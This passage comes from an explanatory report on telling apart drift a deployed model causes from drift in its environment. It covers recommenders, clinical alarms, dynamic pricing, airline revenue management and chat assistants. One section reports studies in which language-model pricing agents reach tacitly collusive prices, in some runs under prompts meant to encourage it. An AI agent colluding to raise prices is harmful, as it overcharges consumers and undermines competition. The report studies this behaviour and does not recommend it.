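The analyst can now tell the two worlds apart, even though the rule contains no randomness. But this works only if interest would naturally fade at the same rate in heavy and light viewers. If heavy viewers tire of cooking faster than light viewers do, a viewer at 200 minutes could drop to 160 without any influence from the recommender, and the analyst can't rule that out from the log.

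More generally, the method assumes that the effects of the features and the prediction add together, and that the natural relation is too simple to reproduce the predictor. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* argues that modern models often have far more parameters than they need to describe the natural relation. However, engineers train a predictor to match that relation as closely as possible, and a closer match leaves less difference between the two for the analyst to use.

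### Cases just above and below a cut-off

When a system makes discrete decisions, people with nearly identical features can get different outputs. Suppose the lender charges 12% to applicants who score below 600 and 8% to everyone else. Among borrowers who score 590 to 599, 10.2% default, compared with 6.8% of those who score 600 to 609. That is a drop of 3.4 percentage points, while the drop between other neighboring ten-point bands is about 0.4 points, so the higher interest rate appears to raise the default rate by about 3 points. This estimate is rough, because with 1,000 borrowers in each band its standard error is about 1.2 points.

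This regression discontinuity design assumes that nothing else relevant changes abruptly at 600. It fails if another lender uses the same cut-off or if people buy points to reach it. A density test may reveal the second problem.

The 3 points apply only to people who score about 600. To apply them to someone who scores 450, the analyst has to assume that a higher rate adds the same risk at every score, but a higher rate might well do more harm to a borrower who is already struggling. The paper recommends using all three methods mainly to predict the effects of small updates, since predictions about a very different model depend more on the assumptions.

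### Outside shocks and a responsive platform

Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, use repeated interactions over time instead. They define the *steerability of consumption* as the average change in what people consume when a platform switches from one action to another. In their model, consumption x and the platform's action u follow

x(t) = f(x(t−1)) + g(u(t−1)) + ξ(t),

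u(t) = h(x(t)) + r(u(t−1)).

The term ξ is an outside shock, such as a news event that sends some viewers to a new topic. The term r makes the platform's next action also depend on its previous one. The original cooking rule lacked this dependence, so outside shocks could not reveal the rule's influence.

Suppose engineers replace the rule with u(t) = 0.4·x(t) + 0.2·u(t−1), so that home pages change gradually. Anna and Ben both watched 100 minutes this week. Anna got 50 extra videos last week and now gets 40 + 10 = 50. Ben got only 10 last week, before a friend got him interested in cooking, and now gets 40 + 2 = 42. If the recommender sustains interest, Anna will average 90 minutes next week and Ben 86.8. If it has no influence, both will average 90. Comparing many such viewers therefore shows whether the recommender influences interest, even though the platform follows a fixed rule.

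This requires shocks in two successive periods. If all viewers start out identical, a shock that occurs only this week makes their scores differ but not their past recommendations, so each score still goes with exactly one number of videos. A shock that occurred only last week determines both this week's score and this week's recommendations. With shocks in both weeks, viewers with different past recommendations can have the same score. Cheng and colleagues prove that two shocks are enough if the platform responds to changes in viewing, and that one is not enough in general.

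One shock can be enough if the system is linear and the analyst observes it for longer. Suppose a shock lifts an average viewer to 100 minutes and nothing else disturbs them. The platform shows 40 extra videos, and a week later the viewer is at 0.7 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 86 minutes. The platform then shows 42.4 extra videos, and the viewer drops to 77.2 minutes. The first drop would also fit a = 0.86 with no influence (b = 0), but the next figure would then be 74. Only a = 0.7 and b = 0.4 fit both steps.

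The assumptions are demanding. The shocks must affect viewers differently, because a contest that raised everyone's interest equally would leave nobody to compare. They must also be independent from week to week. If Ben's friend keeps encouraging him, he will watch more next week for a reason unrelated to the recommender.

The method also compares people with the same current score but different histories, so it goes wrong if history matters in any other way. If Anna has a stronger cooking habit than Ben, for example, the analyst would attribute the effect of her habit to the recommender's 8 additional videos. Cheng and colleagues suggest including measures of long-term habits in x. In a later version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues (2024) add that the method can give a lower bound on performative power without an experiment if their conditions hold.

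### How much history to adjust for

Adjusting for more history removes some errors but makes comparable cases harder to find. Cheng and colleagues show this with US avocado sales from 2015 to 2018, treating price as the action and the number sold as the consumption. They labelled each price and each past level of demand as high or low, then compared sales at high and low prices after the same pattern of past demand.

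| Past periods in the pattern | Patterns in the data | Share of data with no high-price match | Share with no low-price match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 31 | 4.6% | 0% |
| 7 | 89 | 15.1% | 9.0% |
| 9 | 145 | 25.9% | 19.7% |

With nine periods of history, 25.9% of the probability mass belonged to patterns that never occurred with a high price, so the data couldn't show what a high price would have done after them.

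The estimates imply that people bought about 15% fewer avocados at the high price when one period of history is used, and about 14% fewer when three are used. The similarity is some evidence that a short history was enough, but no experiment measured the true effect. If something unrecorded, or from before those three periods, influenced both prices and sales, both estimates could be wrong by a similar amount.

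### Launches, outages and bans

Sometimes an event changes the system for some people and not others, for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. This is called a *natural experiment*.

The most common natural experiment in software is a *staggered launch*. Suppose the video service launches its recommender in the north in March and in the south in June. From February to May, cooking rises from 20% to 29% of watch time in the north and from 20% to 24% in the south. If cooking's share would have risen equally in both regions without the recommender, the *difference-in-differences* estimate of the recommender's effect in the north is 9 − 4 = 5 percentage points.

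The estimate depends on why the north went first. If managers chose it because cooking was already growing quickly there, the two regions would have diverged anyway. Comparing their trends over the year before the launch can expose this, but similar trends in the past don't guarantee similar trends in the spring.

The south's launch in June is less informative because the recommender is still changing results in the north. Suppose it adds 3 points in its first quarter and 2 more in its second, as habits form. While the south gains its first 3 points, the north gains another 2, so comparing them gives an effect of only 1 point instead of 3. The analyst should compare each region with regions where the recommender has not yet launched.

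An *outage* can reveal the recommender's immediate effect on viewing. If the recommender fails for six hours in one region and the home page shows the newest videos instead, the analyst can compare viewing there with viewing elsewhere during the same hours. Six hours is too short for habits formed by the recommender to fade, so the comparison misses its effect on them. Outages also aren't entirely random, since a major live event could overload the servers and change what people want to watch at the same time.

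A *regional ban* on personalised recommendations may last long enough for habits to fade. But publicity about the ban may also change behaviour, and some viewers may move to a rival service or disguise their location. There may also be only one region with a ban, however many people live in it. The analyst can compare its before-and-after change with the changes in, say, 19 regions without a ban. If three of those regions changed as much, the change in the region with the ban could easily be ordinary regional variation.

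Comparing people who choose a setting with people who don't gives weaker evidence, because the two groups may already differ. Viewers who turn off recommendations, for example, may have different tastes from those who leave them on. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2022), in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, discuss such studies as an alternative to platform experiments, which critics fault for lacking oversight and user consent.

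### Alarms that prompt treatment

A readmission warning looks like a false alarm when it prompts follow-up care that prevents the readmission. To avoid this, analysts could look only at patients who received no follow-up care, but doctors don't choose those patients at random.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to return to hospital. Without follow-up care, 50 of them have a 60% risk and the other 50 have a 30% risk, so 45% would return on average. Doctors arrange follow-up for 40 of the riskier patients and 10 of the others. Among the 50 who remain, the expected rate is

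(10 × 60% + 40 × 30%) / 50 = 36%.

If doctors used to choose patients for follow-up regardless of risk, the rate among untreated patients would have been 45%. The model's warnings now look less accurate only because doctors have started to act on them. But doctors leave the safest of the unflagged patients untreated, which makes the model's low-risk predictions look more accurate than they are.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compare six ways to monitor such a model. Each uses a *CUSUM chart*, which adds up how far results have departed from an agreed standard and triggers when the total since any past date becomes too large. The designs combine three standards with two sources of data:

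| Standard that the model must meet | Assumptions if doctors choose the treatment | Assumptions if treatment is random |
|---|---|---|
| Its warnings and reassurances are accurate enough on average | Overlap, and no unrecorded reasons for treatment | Overlap, which the randomisation provides |
| They are accurate enough in each chosen subgroup | The same | The same |
| Its predicted risks are not too extreme for any subgroup | No unrecorded reasons for treatment | None |

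"No unrecorded reasons" means that the data include every factor that is related to the patient's risk and influences doctors' treatment decisions. If doctors choose the treatment, checking accuracy on average or by subgroup also requires an initial period in which the analyst learns how they choose. The analyst can then weight untreated patients as in random exploration, using estimated probabilities instead of recorded ones, which gives the correct 45% in the example. A very accurate model can make this impossible, because doctors may treat everyone it flags.

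In simulations, a chart that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect a change when risk changed for all patients, partly because the model's apparent accuracy had already fallen at launch. In some other cases it was one of the slowest. Among the designs that accounted for treatment, the check for extreme risks was consistently the best at detecting a change. Assigning treatment at random sped up detection only in some cases. Feng and colleagues consider it reasonable to monitor this model with the check for extreme risks while doctors choose the treatment. An alarm from this check is hard to interpret, though, because it may mean that the model was overconfident about a small group from the start.

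Adjusting for treatment doesn't account for every kind of feedback. For example, emergency doctors might be more likely to readmit a patient because the model had classified that patient as high-risk.

### Monitoring only untreated patients

An earlier paper, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann et al., 2022), shows that analysts can monitor untreated patients without weighting if they compare patients with the same predicted risk. This works if doctors have no unrecorded reasons for treatment, or if the bias those reasons cause stays constant.

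Suppose 30% of patients with a certain predicted risk would have nausea after surgery if they got no extra medication. Doctors recognise some of the sicker ones and treat them, so the rate among untreated patients is 25%. If that rate later rises to 35% and the gap between the two rates is still five points, the true risk has risen from 30% to 40%. But if doctors also get better at recognising sicker patients and the gap widens to ten points, the same increase in true risk raises the untreated rate only to 30%, which hides half of the increase.

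It is doubtful that the gap stays constant while doctors are still getting used to a model. The same study describes research on a sepsis warning system in which clinicians' willingness to use the alerts depended on their past experience of the system. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) warns that a model's risk predictions may become less accurate as clinicians adapt to its outputs. In the worst case that Feng and colleagues simulated, the gap and the underlying risk changed at the same moment, and the chart's power fell by 30%.

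Doctors who trust the model too much can also delay an alarm. If they treat nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, a change in risk among high-risk patients barely affects the data from the untreated group. In the simulations, excessive trust substantially delayed detection of such a change but had little effect when risks also changed among low-risk patients.

The researchers tried their chart on 2,434 past surgery records, using a model trained to predict nausea. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and estimated that the shift had begun in May. They give three possible causes: the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected patients' health. Because the study used old records, no doctor had seen the model's predictions, so the drift can't have been model-induced. If the hospital had been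 using the model, the alarm alone could not have ruled that out.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes using similar charts to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI system that grades clinical notes. It notes that rising disagreement could come from the grader, the system that writes the notes, or a change in the patients, and recommends reviewing all three after an alarm.

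### Finding the mechanism that changed

*Drift attribution* divides a change among the steps that produced the data. For the video service, the steps could be who visits, what the recommender shows each type of viewer, and what viewers watch when shown a given page. The analyst estimates each step from the old data and from the new data, then replaces the old steps with the new ones one at a time, recalculating the cooking share after each replacement. Of the ten-point rise, for example, the new mix of viewers might account for 2 points, the new recommendations for 3, and viewers' new responses to the same page for 5. As in crossed replay, the figures can depend on the order of replacement.

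The calculation narrows the search by showing which mechanism changed, but it doesn't show who or what changed it. A change in what the recommender shows to viewers with the same history is a model change, and replaying stored inputs can confirm it. The 5 points from viewers' responses, however, could come from a television contest or from months of recommendations.

Barboza and colleagues would call the change in viewers' responses endogenous in either case, so a reader used to the other meaning of the word could think they had found that the recommender caused the change.

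Their analysis does provide a useful check. A change to a mechanism earlier in the diagram doesn't alter the relation between an outcome and its direct causes. So if viewers with the same interests still respond the same way to the same page, the drift began earlier, perhaps with the mix of viewers or the ranking. The check needs data on all the relevant causes. For example, if patients become more severely ill and nobody records severity, the relation between treatment and recovery can change even though the treatment works as well as before.

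Identifying what changed the mechanism requires outside information. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services used to predict hospital admissions. Monitoring detected a gradual shift in the results of one blood test, LDH, after laboratories began using a new test kit in March 2023. This was environmental drift, because the results would have shifted with or without the model. Without a record of the new kit, the shift could have looked like a change in patients' health.

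### How wrong an assumption would have to be

When analysts can't check an assumption, they can use *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion. This is useful only if they test the conclusion they care about.

In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, Young and Dillon (2026) tested how well causal effects can be estimated without an experiment. In December 2022, Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random group of devices, while other users could choose to turn it on themselves. Young and Dillon estimated the feature's effects from the users who chose it, adjusting for differences between devices, and compared these estimates with the experiment's results.

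Careful adjustment recovered the experimental result for a general measure of performance. For the outcome that the feature was meant to change, even the best methods estimated a fall of 54%, compared with 43% in the experiment. This estimate still comfortably passed the usual sensitivity test, which checks whether a plausible unrecorded factor could reduce the effect to zero. The effect was real and large, so the test result was correct about its existence, but it did not reveal that the estimated size was wrong.

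The recorded factors also explained almost none of the variation in that outcome, which was another warning sign. The test used the strongest recorded factor to judge how strong an unrecorded one could plausibly be, and this is a poor benchmark if the important factors are all unrecorded. Young and Dillon recommend checking how well the recorded factors predict the outcome, and testing against values other than zero, such as the effect at which a feature would no longer be worthwhile.

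For drift, the size of the effect often matters more than whether it exists. In the staggered launch, the recommender appeared to cause five points of the north's nine-point rise. Its true effect would be zero only if other causes had made cooking grow five points more in the north than in the south. But if those causes had made it grow just over half a point more, the recommender would have caused less than half of the rise. If the two regions' growth often differed by a point in the quarters before the launch, the analyst can be fairly confident that the recommender had some effect, but not that it caused most of the rise.

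## Pricing systems that create their own demand data

A firm that sets its own prices can nearly always run an experiment, because changing a price takes seconds. But pricing software often just charges the price that currently looks best, so the firm learns about demand only at those prices.

### Two demand curves that cross

Suppose a shop believes that at a price of p dollars it will sell q = 100 − 5p units a day, but actual demand may be q = 70 − 2p. Ignoring costs, the shop wants the price that maximizes revenue.

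| Price | If q = 100 − 5p | If q = 70 − 2p |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 50 units, $500 | 50 units, $500 |
| $11 | 45 units, $495 | 48 units, $528 |
| $13 | 35 units, $455 | 44 units, $572 |
| $17.50 | 12.5 units, $218.75 | 35 units, $612.50 |

On the first curve, the best price is $10. The shop charges $10, expects to sell 50 units and sells 50, so its forecast looks perfect. If the second curve is the true one, the shop forgoes $112.50 a day, and no amount of data at $10 will reveal it. The shop would also miss demand drifting from the first curve to the second, since sales would stay at 50.

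A trial at $11 can distinguish the two demand curves, because the shop would sell about 45 units a day under one and 48 under the other. If daily sales vary randomly by about seven units, telling the curves apart takes roughly six weeks at $11 but about five days at $13.

### Software that stops learning

*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) analyses a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is true. The seller offers the product to one customer at a time, updates the probability of each curve after every sale or refusal, and always charges the price that maximises expected profit from the next customer.

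In one example, the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. The best price is 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second. When the seller gives the second curve a probability of two thirds, the price with the highest expected profit is exactly 1. Both curves predict the same chance of a sale at that price, so further sales data never change the seller's probability, and the price stays at 1.

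The seller can get stuck this way without starting at two thirds. Harrison and colleagues prove that with straight-line curves the probability can approach that value but never cross it. A seller who starts at one half must therefore end up either at two thirds, which is stuck, or at zero, having correctly ruled out the second curve. Since correct updating leaves the probability unchanged on average,

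0.5 = P(stuck) × 2/3 + P(not stuck) × 0,

so the chance of getting stuck is 3/4. In simulations, the loss after 500 customers averaged about 27 times the best possible profit per customer, and it was still growing steadily.

Crossing curves don't always cause this. In another example, the most profitable price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the seller's belief changes, skipping the crossing point at 0.95, and the seller soon learns which curve is true.

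One remedy is to charge a test price whenever the probability comes close to two thirds. With the best settings, this cut the loss over 2,000 customers to about four customers' worth of profit. But a test price of 1 raised the loss to about 144 customers' worth, because the curves cross at that price and sales there can't show which curve is right.

A real seller rarely knows where the possible demand curves cross. Den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, study a seller who must estimate both the level and the slope of demand. They prove that always charging the price that looks best can permanently miss the true best price. They avoid this by forbidding prices within a *taboo interval* around the average of past prices, which slowly narrows. With one choice of settings, the interval extends 22 cents either side of the average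 after 100 periods and 7 cents after 10,000. The total loss then grows roughly with the square root of time, so the average loss per period shrinks towards zero.

### Demand that also changes by itself

These methods assume that the demand curve does not change. Keskin (2012) found in *Dynamic pricing with demand model uncertainty* that such policies perform poorly when it does. *Chasing Demand*, by Keskin and Zeevi, lets both the level and the slope of the curve change over time. In one of its policies, the seller charges two fixed test prices at regular intervals and estimates demand only from recent tests. For a horizon of 1,000 days, one version tests on two days in every 20 and uses the last 400 days, so each estimate is based on about 40 tests.

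Data from old price tests reduce the noise but may not reflect the current market. Keskin and Zeevi show that gradual change costs the seller more than sudden change, because each step can be too small to detect before it reduces revenue. In the worst case, the loss grows at least as fast as the two-thirds power of time, so a horizon eight times as long means about four times the loss. For sudden changes, they design a policy that keeps checking for a break and loses much less.

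Regular tests also show what kind of drift has occurred. Suppose the shop sold 50 units at $10 and 40 at $12 on the reference date. If it now sells 56 and 46, demand has risen by six units at both prices. If it sells 50 and 46, customers have become less sensitive to price. Short price tests don't show why demand changed. If customers have learned to wait for the shop's frequent discounts, the shop has changed its own demand curve, but the tests can't distinguish that from a recession. To separate the two, the firm would need a holdout group of branches that kept a steady price for months.

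### The spiral-down effect

Airlines sell similar seats at different fares and hold some back for customers who will pay the full one. The number held back is the *protection level*. Under a standard formula, Littlewood's rule, the airline chooses the level ℓ so that

P(full-fare demand ≤ ℓ) = 1 − (low fare / full fare).

With fares of 1 and 0.7, the right side is 0.3. The rule works if full-fare and low-fare customers are separate groups and the low-fare customers book first, but it can fail badly if the same people would buy either ticket.

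Suppose a flight has 100 seats and 100 customers, who all buy a cheap seat if one is available and pay full fare otherwise. The airline forecasts an average of 100 full-fare customers, with random (Poisson) variation, and the rule protects 95 seats for full-fare customers. The other five seats sell at the cheap fare, so the airline records 95 full-fare sales. It then forecasts 95, protects 90 seats, and records 90 full-fare sales.

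| Flight | Forecast of full-fare demand | Seats protected | Full-fare sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 95 | 95 | 98.5 |
| 2 | 95 | 90 | 90 | 97.0 |
| 3 | 90 | 85 | 85 | 95.5 |
| 4 | 85 | 80 | 80 | 94.0 |
| 5 | 80 | 75 | 75 | 92.5 |

Eventually the airline sells every seat at the low fare and earns 70, although every passenger would have paid 1. Its records show full-fare demand falling with each flight, but its customers' willingness to pay has not changed.

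*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses this process mathematically. An earlier conference version (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004) gives an example with the same fares and a more realistic mix of customers: about 50 who buy only cheap tickets, then 50 who buy either, then 50 who buy only full-fare ones. The best protection level is 95, and the airline's original, mistaken model would have set it at 70. When the airline instead kept updating the level from its sales, all ten simulated runs spiralled down to the worst possible level, so it would have done better to keep the level at 70.

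Counting the full-fare customers who found the flight sold out doesn't necessarily correct the airline's estimate of full-fare demand, because it still misses people who would have paid full fare but bought cheap tickets. The airline needs to record when cheap seats were on sale and estimate full-fare demand from periods when they weren't. If it closes the cheap fare at random times, those periods won't just be the busiest ones.

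### Rivals that respond to the price

The shop's two demand curves can both be correct. Suppose there is a rival across the street that charges r dollars, and the shop's sales are

q = 70 − 5p + 3r.

If the rival stays at $10, demand is q = 100 − 5p. If the rival always matches the shop's price, demand is q = 70 − 2p. A trial at $11 therefore gives 45 sales on Monday, before the rival has reacted, and 48 on Tuesday, after its software has matched the price. An analyst who treats the rival as part of the environment will attribute the three extra sales to a change in the market, when the shop caused them by raising its own price, which led the rival to raise its price too.

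If the rival matches within minutes, p and r are equal throughout the log, so the analyst can learn only their combined effect, −5 + 3 = −2. This is another case of the closed-loop problem, in which the loop includes a competitor's software.

If both firms have the same kind of demand curve, the competitive price is $10, where neither can gain by changing its price alone. They earn the most together at $17.50. Software that learns how sales respond after the rival has matched its price will therefore move its price toward $17.50, and customers will pay more than the competitive price. Economists use the term *tacit collusion* for high prices that firms sustain without an agreement.

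Suppose both firms charge $17.50 and the shop undercuts its rival by charging $12.25. It earns about $750 that day, $138 more than before. If the rival then returns to $10 permanently, the shop earns $112.50 less on every later day than it did when both charged $17.50. Undercutting pays only if the shop values tomorrow's revenue at less than about 55% of today's. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) builds on the general result that tacit collusion is sustainable only if the firms are patient enough.

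### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for sudden breaks in how each station set its prices. Most breaks came around the time the software spread.

Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't, so the researchers used adoption decisions at brand headquarters as an *instrument*, which is something that affects whether a station adopts but is assumed to affect its results only through adoption. That assumption would fail if headquarters changed something else at the same time, such as its wholesale contracts.

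According to Assad's earlier working paper, adopting the pricing software raised margins by 9%, but only for stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change when one adopted and rose by 28% when both did. If the software had raised margins only by forecasting demand better, a single adopter should have gained too. The pattern is consistent with weaker competition between the two programs, although it doesn't show how they arrived at higher prices.

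The cause of drift is also hard to assign when margins rise only after both stations adopt pricing software. Suppose the first station adopts in March and sees no change, then its margins rise in September when its neighbour adopts. In the first station's data, this will look like a change in the market. But if the estimates are right, the rise required both stations' software. Removing either program would therefore eliminate the whole 28% increase, so their contributions can't be added together.

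### Simulated agents and language models

In simulations, researchers know which algorithm each firm uses and what the competitive price would be. Many simulations have used *Q-learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error how much each action is worth. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) cites evidence that programs of this general kind can collude tacitly. But Q-learning agents often need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them, so a firm might not want to use one.

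Language models avoid some of these barriers. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that they can work in many settings from plain-language instructions, and discusses experiments on whether they reach collusive prices without being told to collude. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* pairs two GPT-4o agents in a market for 300 rounds, with three runs using a prompt meant to encourage collusion and three using a competitive prompt. If a firm's rival uses such an agent, the rival could change the market overnight by rewording its prompt, and the firm can't replay stored inputs through a system it doesn't own.

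These simulations are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* notes that studies typically use identical or nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets. It examines whether collusion survives when agents differ, using agents based on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also studies markets with a mix of language models. Real competitors differ in their software, costs and information, and any of these differences could make high prices harder to sustain.

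### A procedure for price trials

A firm can separate its own influence from other changes in demand much more reliably if it plans for this before it needs the answer:

1. Schedule the price variation. The firm should pick test prices far enough apart to matter and draw the dates at random in advance, so that nobody can move a test to a busy week. A fixed 21-day cycle would test each price on the same weekday every time.
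2. Log stock-outs. If the shop has only 46 units and charges $11, it sells 46 even when 48 people want one. That is closer to the 45 that the wrong curve predicts. Den Boer and Zwart's results assume a monopolist that never runs out.
3. Log rivals' prices with the time of each change. The firm can then report the response before rivals react separately from the response afterwards.
4. Estimate demand from the scheduled variation only. Suppose a cold week adds 20 units to the first demand curve and the software raises the price to $12. The shop sells 60 units instead of the usual 50 at $10, so a simple fit to the whole log would suggest that higher prices attract customers.

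Suppose the shop charged $10 and sold 50 units on the reference date, and now charges $12 and sells 43. Recent tests, measured before the rival could react, gave 48 sales at $11 and 38 at $13, so each extra dollar still reduces sales by five. The $2 increase therefore accounts for a loss of ten sales, and something else added three. The rival's logged price rose from $10 to $11 over the same period, and earlier tests found that each dollar on its price brings the shop three more customers, which explains the gain. If the rival's price usually rises after the shop's randomly timed increases, the shop probably caused this gain as well. If the rival's price follows wholesale costs and does not respond to the tests, the gain is environmental drift.

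## Assistants that change how people write, ask and decide

People can type anything into a conversational assistant, and as a result they may send a letter, quit a job or change an opinion, which the operator's log may not record. Pricing software, by contrast, takes in a few numbers, and the shop using it can count its sales the same evening.

Analysts usually rely on a language model even to describe the inputs. The model sorts conversations into categories, some of which are vague. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, had GPT-4o-mini judge whether users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot completed their tasks. Two people labelled a sample as a check and agreed with each other only 62% of the time. In WildChat, a public collection of chats, many conversations that the model labelled incomplete had no task, because the user had typed something like "Hi".

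The mix of tasks can also change within months. In its *Economic Index report* on learning curves, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Some students were on winter break, and a wave of sign-ups had brought in more casual users. The models also change quickly. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, or one about every ten weeks, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

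Conversations can drift by four routes:

- new users arrive with different habits;
- existing users learn how to prompt;
- users' language or opinions shift;
- developers train the model on users' feedback, and the changed model changes users again.

### New users with different habits

Hicke and Tomlinson compared two samples of Copilot conversations from April to September 2024. One contained about 1,000 random conversations from each day. The other followed 11,905 people from what was probably their first conversation, since none of them had used Copilot in the previous three months.

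In the daily samples, simple factual questions fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, and requests to write something rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individuals hardly changed, which suggests that the shift did not come mainly from people learning to use the assistant for harder work. Their sentences became 6–10% longer over their time on Copilot, while sentences in the whole population lengthened about three times as much. The number of messages per conversation rose in the population but fell among people who used Copilot on 11 to 25 days.

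Most of the difference came from newcomers. When Hicke and Tomlinson grouped light users by the date they joined, later arrivals behaved differently from earlier ones. Such a difference could produce the whole rise in writing requests. If existing users stayed at 6.1% and newcomers, at 17.1%, supplied half the conversations by September, the average would be 11.6% without any user changing.

The study covers one product in 2024, and its averages could hide opposite changes among individual users. It also can't show why the newcomers joined. The change in the mix of users is environmental if they joined because of an advertisement, but partly model-induced if they joined because friends had shown them what the assistant wrote.

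In Anthropic's data from one week of February 2026, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was 3 points when users were compared on the same narrow task, and 4 after also adjusting for model, country and type of use. Anthropic suggests that people may learn by doing, but acknowledges that early adopters may have differed from later users from the start and that the data leave out everyone who quit.

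Quitting alone could produce such a gap. Suppose half of all new users succeed 80% of the time and the other half 60%, for an average of 70%. If three quarters of the second half give up, the average among those who remain is 76%, although nobody has improved. The Copilot study is better evidence on learning because it followed the same people. Their completion rate rose by at most 2%.

### Learning to prompt

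*Prompt adaptation* is the change people make to their prompts in response to how a model behaves. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured it with image generators. The study randomly assigned 1,893 people to the older DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote each prompt without telling them. Everyone had at least ten tries to reproduce a target image, and the best-performing fifth of participants earned a bonus. A neural network scored how closely the results matched the target.

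People using DALL-E 3 wrote 24% longer prompts and got closer matches. To find out how much of the gain came from the prompts, the researchers ran the prompts from the first two groups through both models. The table shows the change in similarity relative to the old prompts on the old model.

| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

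The better model accounts for 0.0084 of the total, or 51%, and the better prompts account for roughly the other half. This is crossed replay with people randomly assigned to models, so the model caused the difference in prompts.

The even split depends on the order of the steps. Changing the prompts first and the model second attributes 0.0020 to the prompts and 0.0144, or 88%, to the model. The longer prompts were useful mainly because DALL-E 3 could follow them. The estimate for the prompts' half is also imprecise, because its p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.001 to 0.015.

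GPT-4's automatic rewriting of users' prompts removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage, because it added details that weren't in the target image. An operator whose product rewrites prompts should therefore log both the original and rewritten versions. Otherwise, the operator could mistake a change in the rewriting for a change in users.

The experiment lasted at most 25 minutes, and participants had money at stake and could immediately see how well each prompt worked. Everyday users seem to settle into habits instead. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) examined about 140,000 WildChat sessions from 7,955 users and found that how they phrased requests stabilised within a handful of sessions. Users began to experiment again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

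Zhu and colleagues make no causal claim, since people chose when to switch. WildChat identifies users only by hashed IP addresses, and its users resemble Copilot's most active ones, according to Hicke and Tomlinson. But if the pattern holds more widely, prompts will change most just after an update, when the model has changed too. Random assignment would therefore be most useful in those weeks.

### Words that spread into speech

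Early ChatGPT models used some words, such as "delve", far more than people did. These words soon became more common in scientific abstracts and peer reviews, but writers may have pasted in ChatGPT's text rather than changed how they write. An assistant's log has the same problem, because a user's message may contain text from an earlier answer.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked at speech instead. A later version of the study covers 824,634 podcast episodes up to April 2026, which the researchers had screened for unscripted conversation. They had to rule out the possibility that the words were becoming popular anyway, and did so in several ways:

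- **A comparison for each word.** They combined words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids into a weighted mix that had followed the same path as "delve" before ChatGPT's release. The mix estimates how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts, actual use was about 44% higher 13 to 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%).
- **False dates.** They repeated the analysis for 28 earlier dates, as if ChatGPT had come out then, and found almost no change in the words it favours.
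- **Strength of preference.** Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. The average rise was smaller when they included words that it favoured less.

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), another study of unscripted speech, more cautiously suggests that language models may have amplified words that were already on the rise. It argues that firm evidence would require tracking individual speakers and their exposure to AI. The comparison words and false dates answer much of this objection. Some of the favoured words might have been about to rise sharply anyway, but it would be a strange coincidence if the ones ChatGPT favours most did so together just after its release.

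An experiment with 496 people supports the causal explanation. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people noticed the pattern. This shows that a short chat can change someone's word choice for a few minutes, but not that the change lasts for months.

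The podcast effect didn't last for every word. By the final six months of data, "delve" was about 15% below its expected level in science and technology podcasts. Yakura and colleagues think people began to avoid it once it had a reputation as an AI word, and newer models also use it less. Avoidance would be model-induced drift in the opposite direction, and the other explanation begins with a change in the models. An analyst who compared only 2022 with 2026 would have missed the rise.

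### Persuasion trials

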